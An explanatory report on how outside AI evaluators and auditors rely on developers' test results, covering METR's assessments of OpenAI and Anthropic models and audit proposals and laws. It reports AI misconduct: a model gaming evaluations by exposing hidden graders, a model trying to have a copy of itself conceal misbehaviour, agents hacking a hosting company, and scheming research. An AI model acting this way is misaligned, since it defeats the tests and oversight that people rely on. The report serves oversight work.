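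The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that work together on AI testing, recommends always grading outputs the same way if they will be compared. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* allows more flexibility in prompts and settings, because an evaluator may need to adapt them to a model to find out what it can do. It asks evaluators who adjust a test as they go to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. If the developer provided such a record, the lead auditor could often explain a gap between the developer's results and an outsider's without running any tests.

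Finally, the *test items* may have changed while the benchmark kept its name. OpenAI's launch table gave Astra 61.2 and Sol 60.9 on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis later changed the benchmarks in the index, and in version 4.3 it gives the models 53 and 47, so Astra's lead has grown from 0.3 points to 6. Sometimes only the checks on the answers change. Terminal-Bench 4.1 scores the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but with updated verifiers, according to Artificial Analysis's *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. An auditor therefore needs a benchmark's version number as well as its name.

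### When two testers get the same wrong answer

Even if an outsider matches all of these conditions and gets the developer's score, the test itself may be bad. In SWE-bench Pro, models make changes to real software projects and are graded with tests they do not see. OpenAI recommended the benchmark to other developers in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), but withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit that it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

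OpenAI first ran an automated filter on the 731 public tasks to look for faults, and it flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and the engineers judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the 731. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

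Some broken tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring a detail that the instructions never mentioned. Others had tests so incomplete that an unfinished solution could pass.

The scores suggest that models were passing tasks they should not have been able to pass. OpenAI says the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70%. To reach 80.3%, it would also have to pass at least a third of the broken ones. It might do that because the tests were incomplete, because it guessed the unstated requirements, or because it remembered the original code. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

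An outsider running the same model on the same tasks would probably also have got close to 80.3%. That would have confirmed that OpenAI reported the score accurately, but not that the model could do 80% of such work.

OpenAI's audit is also a developer's finding, and nobody appears to have re-performed it. OpenAI has an interest in the result, since a broken benchmark would excuse its models' failures, although it would also cast doubt on their successes. The two reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed among the other 445.

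The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* comes closest to checking OpenAI's audit. It separately audits the whole set and judges 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. It does not repeat OpenAI's audit, because it counts only tasks that a good solution would fail, whereas OpenAI also counted tasks that a bad solution could pass. Its lower figure therefore does not contradict OpenAI's. The post still makes it more likely that the benchmark has a serious problem, whatever the exact percentage.

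The 30% figure is best cited as unvalidated. The argument about re-runs holds without it, because one faulty task can lead two careful testers to record the same wrong result.

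## How do AI evaluators treat results they did not produce?

AI evaluators often receive results from the company whose model they are assessing. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI models can do without human help. It lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023, 12 of which it carried out in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. METR accepts no payment for this work, but developers give it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text they charge customers for.

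Developers also give METR test scores, survey results and internal documents, and METR has handled these quite differently from one report to the next.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its Codex harness and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

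METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. Sol cheated too often for the measurement to work. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would grade it with. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it tested in the same harness, although it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

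The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. If METR discards these attempts, it has no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

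METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly better at software and research tasks than the best existing models, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It also judged that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. METR cited the long-term trend in AI capabilities and "other benchmark scores shared with us by OpenAI" as its reasons.

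This conclusion fails the removal check because, without OpenAI's scores, METR would have only the trend and its own measurement. The trend predicts how capable a typical new model will be, but METR needed to know whether Sol was typical, and its own measurement could not rule out that Sol was far above the trend. METR has therefore adopted OpenAI's scores. It discloses their source, but its published summary does not name the benchmarks or describe any check on the results.

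Adopting OpenAI's results may still have been reasonable. If these were ordinary coding benchmarks, OpenAI had a commercial reason to get the highest scores it could, and when outsiders later ran Sol on Terminal-Bench, their scores were within about three points of OpenAI's. Cheating would also tend to raise a benchmark score, so a model that cheats and still gets an unremarkable score probably doesn't have much hidden ability. The case is weaker on task length, because a benchmark of short tasks might not distinguish a model that can manage 11 hours of work from one that can manage 270 hours, and METR's own test had left that question open.

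METR also based some of its conclusions about Sol's behaviour on internal incidents that OpenAI reported to it, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and disclosed these incidents, because a company that catches this kind of misbehaviour would probably also catch something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power.

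METR could only see the incidents that OpenAI had noticed and chosen to share. A monitoring system that caught clumsy misbehaviour but missed the skilful kind would produce much the same list. METR partly recognises this, writing that it could become more worried if future models misbehave less, since they may have learned to avoid detection. It adds that an evaluator cannot settle this with ordinary pre-release tests, because doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

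### OpenAI's right of review

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. It warns that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

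A developer's right to block a report makes published reports less reliable only if the evaluator softens its conclusions to get them approved, which METR says it did not do. Suppose an evaluator writes 100 reports and developers block the 10 that are alarming. The other 90 are as reliable as they would have been if all 100 had come out. But a reader of those 90 would wrongly conclude that the evaluator had never found anything alarming, and would learn nothing from the absence of a report on a particular model.

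METR had better terms for an earlier pilot project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which it sent questionnaires to several developers. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, but they could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR did not note every redaction. They could also leave the pilot at any point before approving the use of their non-public information, and METR would not disclose that they had left. Readers therefore can't tell whether a company dropped out because it disliked what METR was finding.

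In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how it builds its models.

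### Anthropic's case that its models could not automate research

Evaluators can also assess a developer's argument without testing the model. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May, METR reviewed the report's reasoning and evidence on this point, including some non-public material, but did not re-run Anthropic's tests.

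Anthropic surveyed its own staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic also counted one person's missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, a mistake like that would shift the result by five percentage points.

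METR also found that Anthropic had considered only whether its models could fully automate research, though AI might dangerously speed up research well before it could do all of it.

METR writes that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because, since the model's release, METR's own evaluations had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them.

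METR's conclusion would stand even if Anthropic had never surveyed its staff. Anthropic's own case relied on that survey, internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's conclusion rests mostly on its own tests, because the lack of public reports is fairly weak evidence: a company that had automated some of its research might well keep quiet about it. METR had also seen confidential material that could have influenced its opinion. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR writes that it tries to indicate wherever non-public evidence informed its conclusions.

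METR published two versions of this review. One covers Anthropic's report as METR first received it, and the other anticipates Anthropic's corrections. METR recommends the first to readers. This is a sensible precaution, because readers of the second alone would see a sounder argument without knowing how weak the original was. For a similar reason, financial auditors make component auditors report the errors they find, even those the company has already corrected.

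### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR relied much more heavily on a developer's data in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks.

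The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic supplied. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and grading rubrics. It also saw figures for training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and the amount of code staff produced, and it interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

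The main estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate is more uncertain than its confidence interval shows. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress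 from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR checked much of this. It could recalculate the growth rate from the scores, try other analyses, and look at some of the tasks to see what they measured. But the list of what Anthropic supplied does not mention access to run the unreleased models, which METR would have needed to re-perform the benchmark tests.

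Those unreleased models affect the result. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included newer models. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. The strongest evidence for acceleration therefore comes from models that only Anthropic can test.

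METR's estimate relies almost entirely on Anthropic's scores. METR had little choice but to use them, since nobody else has scores for these models. METR was right to give a somewhat wider range than the confidence interval, because the interval accounts only for the scatter in the scores, not for the chance that Anthropic's tests were faulty.

### The staff polls

Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model gave a much higher number in informal Slack polls, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

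METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because, according to Infobae, respondents had put little effort into their answers, and because an individual working faster does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

The second reason can account for the entire gap between 12 and 2. Suppose a research project used to take 11 months, with six spent on work that AI can speed up and five spent waiting for training runs that AI cannot shorten. If staff do their part 12 times as fast, it takes half a month and the project takes five and a half months, half as long as before. If they do it only 6 times as fast, their part takes one month and the project takes six, which is 1.8 times as fast as before. In this example, doubling the staff's productivity barely changes the speed of the project. The share of the work that AI cannot speed up matters more, and the polls did not ask about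 that.

METR's estimate of 1.9 comes from the benchmark scores, so deleting the polls would not change it. The polls matter slightly more for METR's view of the cause. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but that alone does not show that AI was. One of METR's main findings is that interviews and surveys "are consistent with AI usage causing a doubling" in the pace of progress. METR therefore gives the staff's answers some weight, discounting the polls instead of citing them as unvalidated.

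People who repeat the figure can easily leave out METR's doubts about it. The Indian Express listed the 12-fold gain among its key takeaways and said it came from informal polls, but did not mention METR's low opinion of those polls. A reader could reasonably have assumed that METR had measured the gain.

### What the redactions left out

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. METR discloses at the top of the public version that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers" and includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

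This redaction statement is useful because it shows who had the right to remove material, whether they did so, and whether METR's conclusions depend on what is missing, but not what the missing evidence was or how strongly it supported the conclusions. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it all. Another evaluator with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion.

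Readers can apply the removal check themselves by ignoring everything they can't see. They could keep a weaker form of the finding that Anthropic has sped up, because METR published the 1.9 estimate and its interval. They would have to drop METR's finding that it saw no sign of a serious bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, according to thezvi. METR also said that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times and that it was not confident in this finding. Another auditor who mentions the finding should cite it as unvalidated.

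Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would add to the risks that worry METR.

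That is a serious argument, but it would be more convincing if someone other than Anthropic decided what to remove. The company was about to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out, and it had an interest in how the report read. Investors do not see a financial auditor's working papers either, but a regulator can inspect them. No regulator has similar access to METR's full report, and thezvi suggests that Congress should ask to see it.

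METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded a factor of 2. METR worked through the private figures and found that one leading indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times.

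The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure Anthropic was. An evaluator with only the public version could therefore have quoted it accurately, named Anthropic as the source, added a disclaimer and still misled its readers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

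METR handled confidential evidence differently in its earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports. In October 2025, it reviewed the redactions themselves and found that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified them on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. This opinion is more useful to readers than Anthropic's explanation alone, because METR had seen the missing text. However, in its updated review of the February 2026 report, METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

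In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed public and non-public evidence separately. Readers can look up the public items and see roughly how much of the case remains without the others. METR also said that its view of the model was influenced by its own time-horizon results, which it had not collected for this review. An evaluator's older results belong on the list too, because they can shape its opinion as much as anything the developer sends.

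### When developers cite outside evaluators

Developers quote outside evaluators in system cards and public statements, and readers may take an evaluator's agreement as independent confirmation. How much it confirms depends on where the evaluator got its evidence.

If OpenAI wrote in a system card that METR had judged Sol to be below the Critical level for self-improvement, the statement would be accurate. But METR based that judgment partly on scores that OpenAI had given it, so a reader who treated OpenAI's scores and METR's judgment as two separate pieces of evidence would be counting the scores twice. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to add that METR's own measurement was inconclusive and that METR had therefore used OpenAI's results as well.

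McCandlish's response to the November report raises the same problem. He described METR's work as an independent, external view and wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat also quotes him as saying METR had complete independence to form its conclusions. METR may well have formed its judgment independently, but it didn't have independent evidence because it and Anthropic were looking at the same scores from the same company.

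There are now at least three published estimates of how much Anthropic has sped up. According to thezvi, the Claude Opus 5.5 system card put it at 1.5 times or more. The Haiku 5.5 system card put it at 1.7 times, and METR put it at 1.9. All three estimates depend on Anthropic's data, so they are not independent measurements.

A developer can also quote only the favourable half of a mixed verdict. After METR's May review, Anthropic could truthfully have written that METR agreed with its conclusion about the risk from Opus 4.6. But METR also found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish that conclusion, which matters more to a reader deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next risk report.

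An outside evaluator may not have examined the released product at all. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, worked on the safeguards meant to prevent harmful use of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute could not verify the final configuration of those safeguards, and OpenAI cited its own testing campaigns. Those campaigns are therefore the only tests of the final configuration that could support a claim that the safeguards worked, though the institute's inability to verify the safeguards does not mean they were weak.

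A reader who sees a government institute named near such a claim may assume the institute confirmed it. OpenAI can avoid this by saying in the same sentence that only its own staff tested the final version. It could also ask the institute to test that version after release and publish the result, whatever it is.

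## What do AI audit standards and laws say about relying on others' results?

METR decides for itself how far to rely on a developer's results, and AI audit standards and laws give it little guidance. They focus on how independent an auditor must be and what access it should get. They less often address whether an auditor may rely on someone else's tests, must tell readers when it has done so, or must rerun any of the tests.

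The most detailed proposal is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which sets out four AI Assurance Levels. Each level shows how confident an auditor is and what the auditor has taken on trust. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and his 47 co-authors include staff from METR and other testing organisations. The levels have no legal force, and according to the paper, its co-authors do not all endorse every part of it.

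### The four levels

At level 1, "limited assurance", an auditor spends a few weeks on one AI system. The auditor can send prompts to several versions of the model, read the model's chain of thought and switch some safeguards off. It runs its own private tests for dangerous abilities, reads what the company gives it and interviews key staff. For much else, such as how the company trained the model, it relies only on the company's statements and takes them "largely at face value". Brundage and colleagues concede that level 1 work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

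They say that an auditor at this level could conclude, for example, that it found no evidence in a three-week evaluation that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Besides its own tests, the auditor may also be relying on the company to say what it tested. If the company says this is the version it will release, and the auditor cannot check, a conclusion about the released product fails the removal check, and the auditor can draw conclusions only about the version it was given.

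At level 2, "moderate assurance", the audit takes months and covers the company's practices as well as its models. The auditor reads internal safety documents, samples logs and interviews staff from several departments. It can use the company's documents to decide where to look, but it should draw its conclusions from evidence it gathered directly. It also verifies that the model it examines is the one the company deploys.

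Re-performance first appears at level 2, where the paper's list of methods includes reproducing a sample of the company's internal evaluations to verify that the company ran them as described. This could expose a developer that ran a test several ways and reported only the most convenient result. But it is unclear whether the auditor has to do this, because the paper's short definition of level 2 sets minimum requirements for time, access, documents, monitoring and interviews, and none for reproducing evaluations.

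A sample can also miss badly run evaluations. Suppose a developer ran 40 internal evaluations, four of them badly, and the auditor repeats eight chosen at random. Even if repeating a badly run evaluation always exposed the problem, the auditor would have a 39% chance of missing all four. Repeating 20 would lower this to about 5%.

Brundage and colleagues accept that a level 2 auditor has to assume its sample is representative. That is reasonable if the auditor chose the sample at random. But according to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors usually choose to replicate surprising or borderline results. Those results may show little about the rest. Choosing them is still sensible because an error in one of them could change the decision to release the model, but the auditor can't use them to vouch for the tests it didn't repeat.

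One of the paper's model conclusions for level 2 is unclear on this point: "We independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations". An auditor that reproduced eight of 40 evaluations should give both numbers and explain how it chose the eight. Otherwise, readers will assume it also checked the other 32.

Brundage and colleagues designed levels 3 and 4 to catch companies that conceal things. At level 3, the auditor would stay for years, continuously monitor the company's training and deployment of models, and be able to examine any part of the company. It would directly verify every material part of the company's safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough. The company could not base an important safety claim on a result that no outsider had checked, although the auditor might check it by watching the original test instead of repeating it. An oversight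 body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself.

A level 4 auditor assumes that the company may be trying to deceive it. Inspectors arrive unannounced, and the auditors use hardware checks to confirm what the company's chips have been running. Several teams with "no shared dependencies" also verify the company's claims independently, which should reduce the risk that two clean results are wrong for the same reason. Level 4 is meant for uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

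They estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at levels 3 and 4, but they call these figures very uncertain. In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable and thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year, given investment in standard methods and in protecting companies' secrets. They called level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible at that time, but thought both might be ready in 2027 with enough investment. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

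Even an assessment as long and deep as METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 may include no re-performance.

### Who is responsible for borrowed work

Few firms have experts in hacking, biology and corporate governance, so Brundage and colleagues expect lead auditors to use subcontractors. The lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit, including its conclusions. This is close to the international rule for group audits, and it would not allow an American-style report that makes another firm responsible for one part.

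The paper recognises that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor that did all the real work. It suggests that lead auditors might have to sign their findings, a requirement that research has linked to better financial audits. Signing gives the lead auditor a stronger reason to check the subcontractor's work, but a firm without biologists may still be unable to judge a biology test.

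In the cyberattack case, the other provider is not a subcontractor, because the lead auditor did not commission its test. The paper comes closest to this situation in its discussion of information security. If a company has hired a separate firm to test its defences against hackers, the lead auditor should get that firm's findings and make sure that no risk is missed by both assessments. That discussion does not explain whether the lead auditor becomes responsible for the findings once it uses them.

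The paper is clearer about what the lead auditor should disclose. The auditor's report should state the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind each, and any reservations. It should also list what the auditor left out and why, for example because the company denied access. But the paper's list of what to report does not specifically include labeling each result that came from someone else, so an auditor could follow it and still mix borrowed results with its own.

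An investigation of OpenAI shows why the exclusions matter. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three investigators examined the incident in a report that METR published in August 2026. They had agreed the investigation's scope with OpenAI, and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that it excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training. OpenAI published its own explanation on the same day as the report, saying that complex cheating had become more common during a training run and that training had then reinforced it. This explanation was outside the investigators' scope, but someone who read both reports might think they had confirmed it.

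When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw "adverse inferences". They cite the financial auditing standards ISA 705 and AS 3105 as precedents, but under those standards an auditor normally qualifies or disclaims its opinion rather than concluding that the accounts are wrong.

The difference would matter if the developer refused to hand over the scores from its novice study. A lead auditor that drew an adverse inference might conclude that the model probably does help novices, while one that followed the financial standards would reach no conclusion. The financial approach seems the better default, because a developer may have an honest reason to refuse that the auditor finds unconvincing. But a developer with something to hide may benefit when the auditor reaches no conclusion, and a regulator could reasonably block a release until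 it gets an answer.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that each certification specify the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that it lapse or go back for review if these change materially. The same should apply when an auditor relies on others' results. If the lead auditor adopts the other provider's finding and the developer then retrains the model, the lead auditor has to reconsider its own conclusion too.

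### Confirming a test or using another method

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessments by purpose. In a *confirmation*, the assessor examines how the developer ran its evaluation and whether the results support its conclusions. In a *robustness* assessment, the assessor tests the same safety claim with its own methods. In *supplementation*, the developer brings in outsiders because it lacks expertise or staff.

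An assessor can confirm a developer's assessment without re-running any tests. The Forum counts replication and reviews of a test's design as confirmation, but also "holistic review", in which the assessor traces the developer's argument from its results to its conclusion and looks for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report was largely of this kind. A developer could therefore truthfully announce that outsiders had confirmed its assessment when they had only read it, so readers need to know which kind of confirmation took place.

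The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, while models close to one might also benefit from robustness testing. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it can be circular. If a developer's weak test makes a model look harmless, that result can become the reason for not testing the model another way.

Supplementation can also mislead readers who count outsiders' results as independent evidence. Suppose a developer has no biologists, so it hires a firm to design a biology test for the developer's risk assessment. Even if the firm does excellent work, the developer may have chosen the question, the model version and the deadline. A lead auditor should find out about such choices before using the firm's result to corroborate the developer's.

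The Forum presents all this as a description of what its members do or have considered. It does not prescribe standards, so it does not require assessors to re-perform a test.

### AEF-1

Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum of that name as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations. The forum recommends standards for agreements between evaluators and developers. Its first standard, AEF-1 (2025), sets "minimum operating conditions" for independent third-party evaluations. Brundage and colleagues use AEF-1 to judge whether published assessments identify the evaluator and disclose the scope of the work, limits on access and any restrictions on publication.

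By their account, AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Payment should not depend on the results. Evaluators must be free to choose their metrics, their ways of drawing out a model's abilities and their criteria for success, and should not be limited to validating an approach the company has selected.

This freedom protects an evaluator from a developer that wants it only to repeat a weak test. It also lets an evaluator meet the standard without repeating any of the developer's tests, and so without finding out whether the developer's published figures are right.

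Brundage and colleagues mention no provision in AEF-1 on using other people's results. AEF-1's disclosures would still help a reader judge how much the evaluator had to accept without checking. For example, an evaluator that could only query the released model would have to disclose that limit, and readers could infer that it had not checked the developer's claims about earlier versions.

The Canadian government's advice goes further on what evaluators should disclose about their own tests. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends being as transparent as possible by default, with enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to replicate it. If the other provider in the cyberattack case had followed this advice, the lead auditor would have known about the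 limit of twenty commands and might have been able to repeat the test.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the Code sets out when developers need independent assessments. Under Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, a signatory must test a model internally and also have qualified outside evaluators test it.

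A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the signatory searched early and could not find anyone qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, information and time, but the Code does not specify what "adequate" means in practice or whether an evaluator may use the developer's results in reaching its own conclusions. Evaluators must run their own tests, so they cannot just read the system card, but they don't have to repeat the developer's tests.

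The exception for similar models lets a developer use findings about an older model to justify doing less testing on a new one. This reliance is easy to miss, so anyone who cites the new model's safety assessment should find out which model the outsiders tested.

The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate models itself, through APIs (the interfaces that customers' software uses to query a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, reports that draft rules would extend this to model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. With that access, the Commission could re-run many internal tests that an ordinary auditor cannot. It would not be required to re-run them, however, and will have to choose which results are worth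 the effort of checking.

### Illinois

Illinois goes further than the EU's voluntary Code by legally requiring regular audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to MINT Research, the law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent compliance audit every year from January 1, 2028, and to publish a high-level summary.

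A compliance audit may reveal little about whether a test result is correct. Suppose a developer promises in its safety policy to run a hacking test before every release. An auditor could confirm from the records that the developer ran the test on time and followed its own procedure, and report that it complied. The test harness might still have stopped the model after twenty commands. A reader who saw only "the developer complied with its testing policy" in the summary could easily think the auditor had also confirmed that the model was safe.

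MINT Research's account of the law mentions no rule about relying on other people's tests or re-performing them. The auditor's contract could instead specify which results the auditor will repeat and which it will only inspect, and the published summary could include the same list.

The table puts the same questions to each text. The entries for AEF-1 and SB 315 cover only the provisions described above.

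| Text | May an auditor rely on others' tests? | Must it disclose this? | Must it re-perform any? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance level 1 (proposal) | Relies heavily on the company's statements | Should state the level, exclusions and reasoning | No |
| Assurance level 2 (proposal) | Should base conclusions on direct evidence | As for level 1 | A sample is among the listed methods |
| Assurance levels 3 and 4 (proposal) | Should verify all material safety claims | As for level 1 | Must verify directly, not necessarily by re-running |
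| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, some confirmation is review only | No binding rule | No |
| AEF-1 | No rule reported | Must disclose conflicts of interest and limits on access | No rule reported; evaluators choose their methods |
| EU Code of Practice | Silent, but outsiders must run tests of their own | Silent on borrowed results | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No rule reported | Developer must publish a summary; no rule on borrowed results reported | No rule reported |

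### Getting access without exposing secrets

Even an auditor with a legal right to deep access may not be able to repeat a test if the developer must protect its model weights and the evaluator must protect its questions. According to MINT Research, AVERI and Google tried a technical solution in the summer of 2026. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. Google put in an encrypted copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and AVERI put in encrypted prompts from the unused reserve of the AILuminate safety benchmark.

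Google and AVERI each had to approve the code before the enclave would run it. The hardware supplied evidence that it was running only the approved code. Google could hide trade secrets in its part of the code, but the design limited the hidden sections to a list of approved operations with no network access, to keep them from leaking AVERI's prompts. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. It gave Google a confidential report, and neither organization published a score.

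The pilot did not fully achieve this design. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect some of Google's code. Google's own services also signed and verified the evidence about what the hardware was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. According to the project's technical report, the computing overhead was under 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. The model was also small enough to run on a single chip, and the method's developers have not yet extended the method to large clusters.

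A lead auditor might use a similar arrangement to re-run another provider's secret tests. But if it could not see the questions either, it could confirm the score but not judge whether the questions were good. Re-running the tests this way would not have caught the faulty tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro, for example. To check the questions, the lead auditor would need the other provider to let at least one person from its team read a sample of them.

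Repeating a test on the finished model also can't show what happened earlier in training. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend), argues that signs of it may appear partway through training and then disappear from view. In a single scenario about breaking promises, Apollo found that a late checkpoint of a version of OpenAI's o3 sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier checkpoint.

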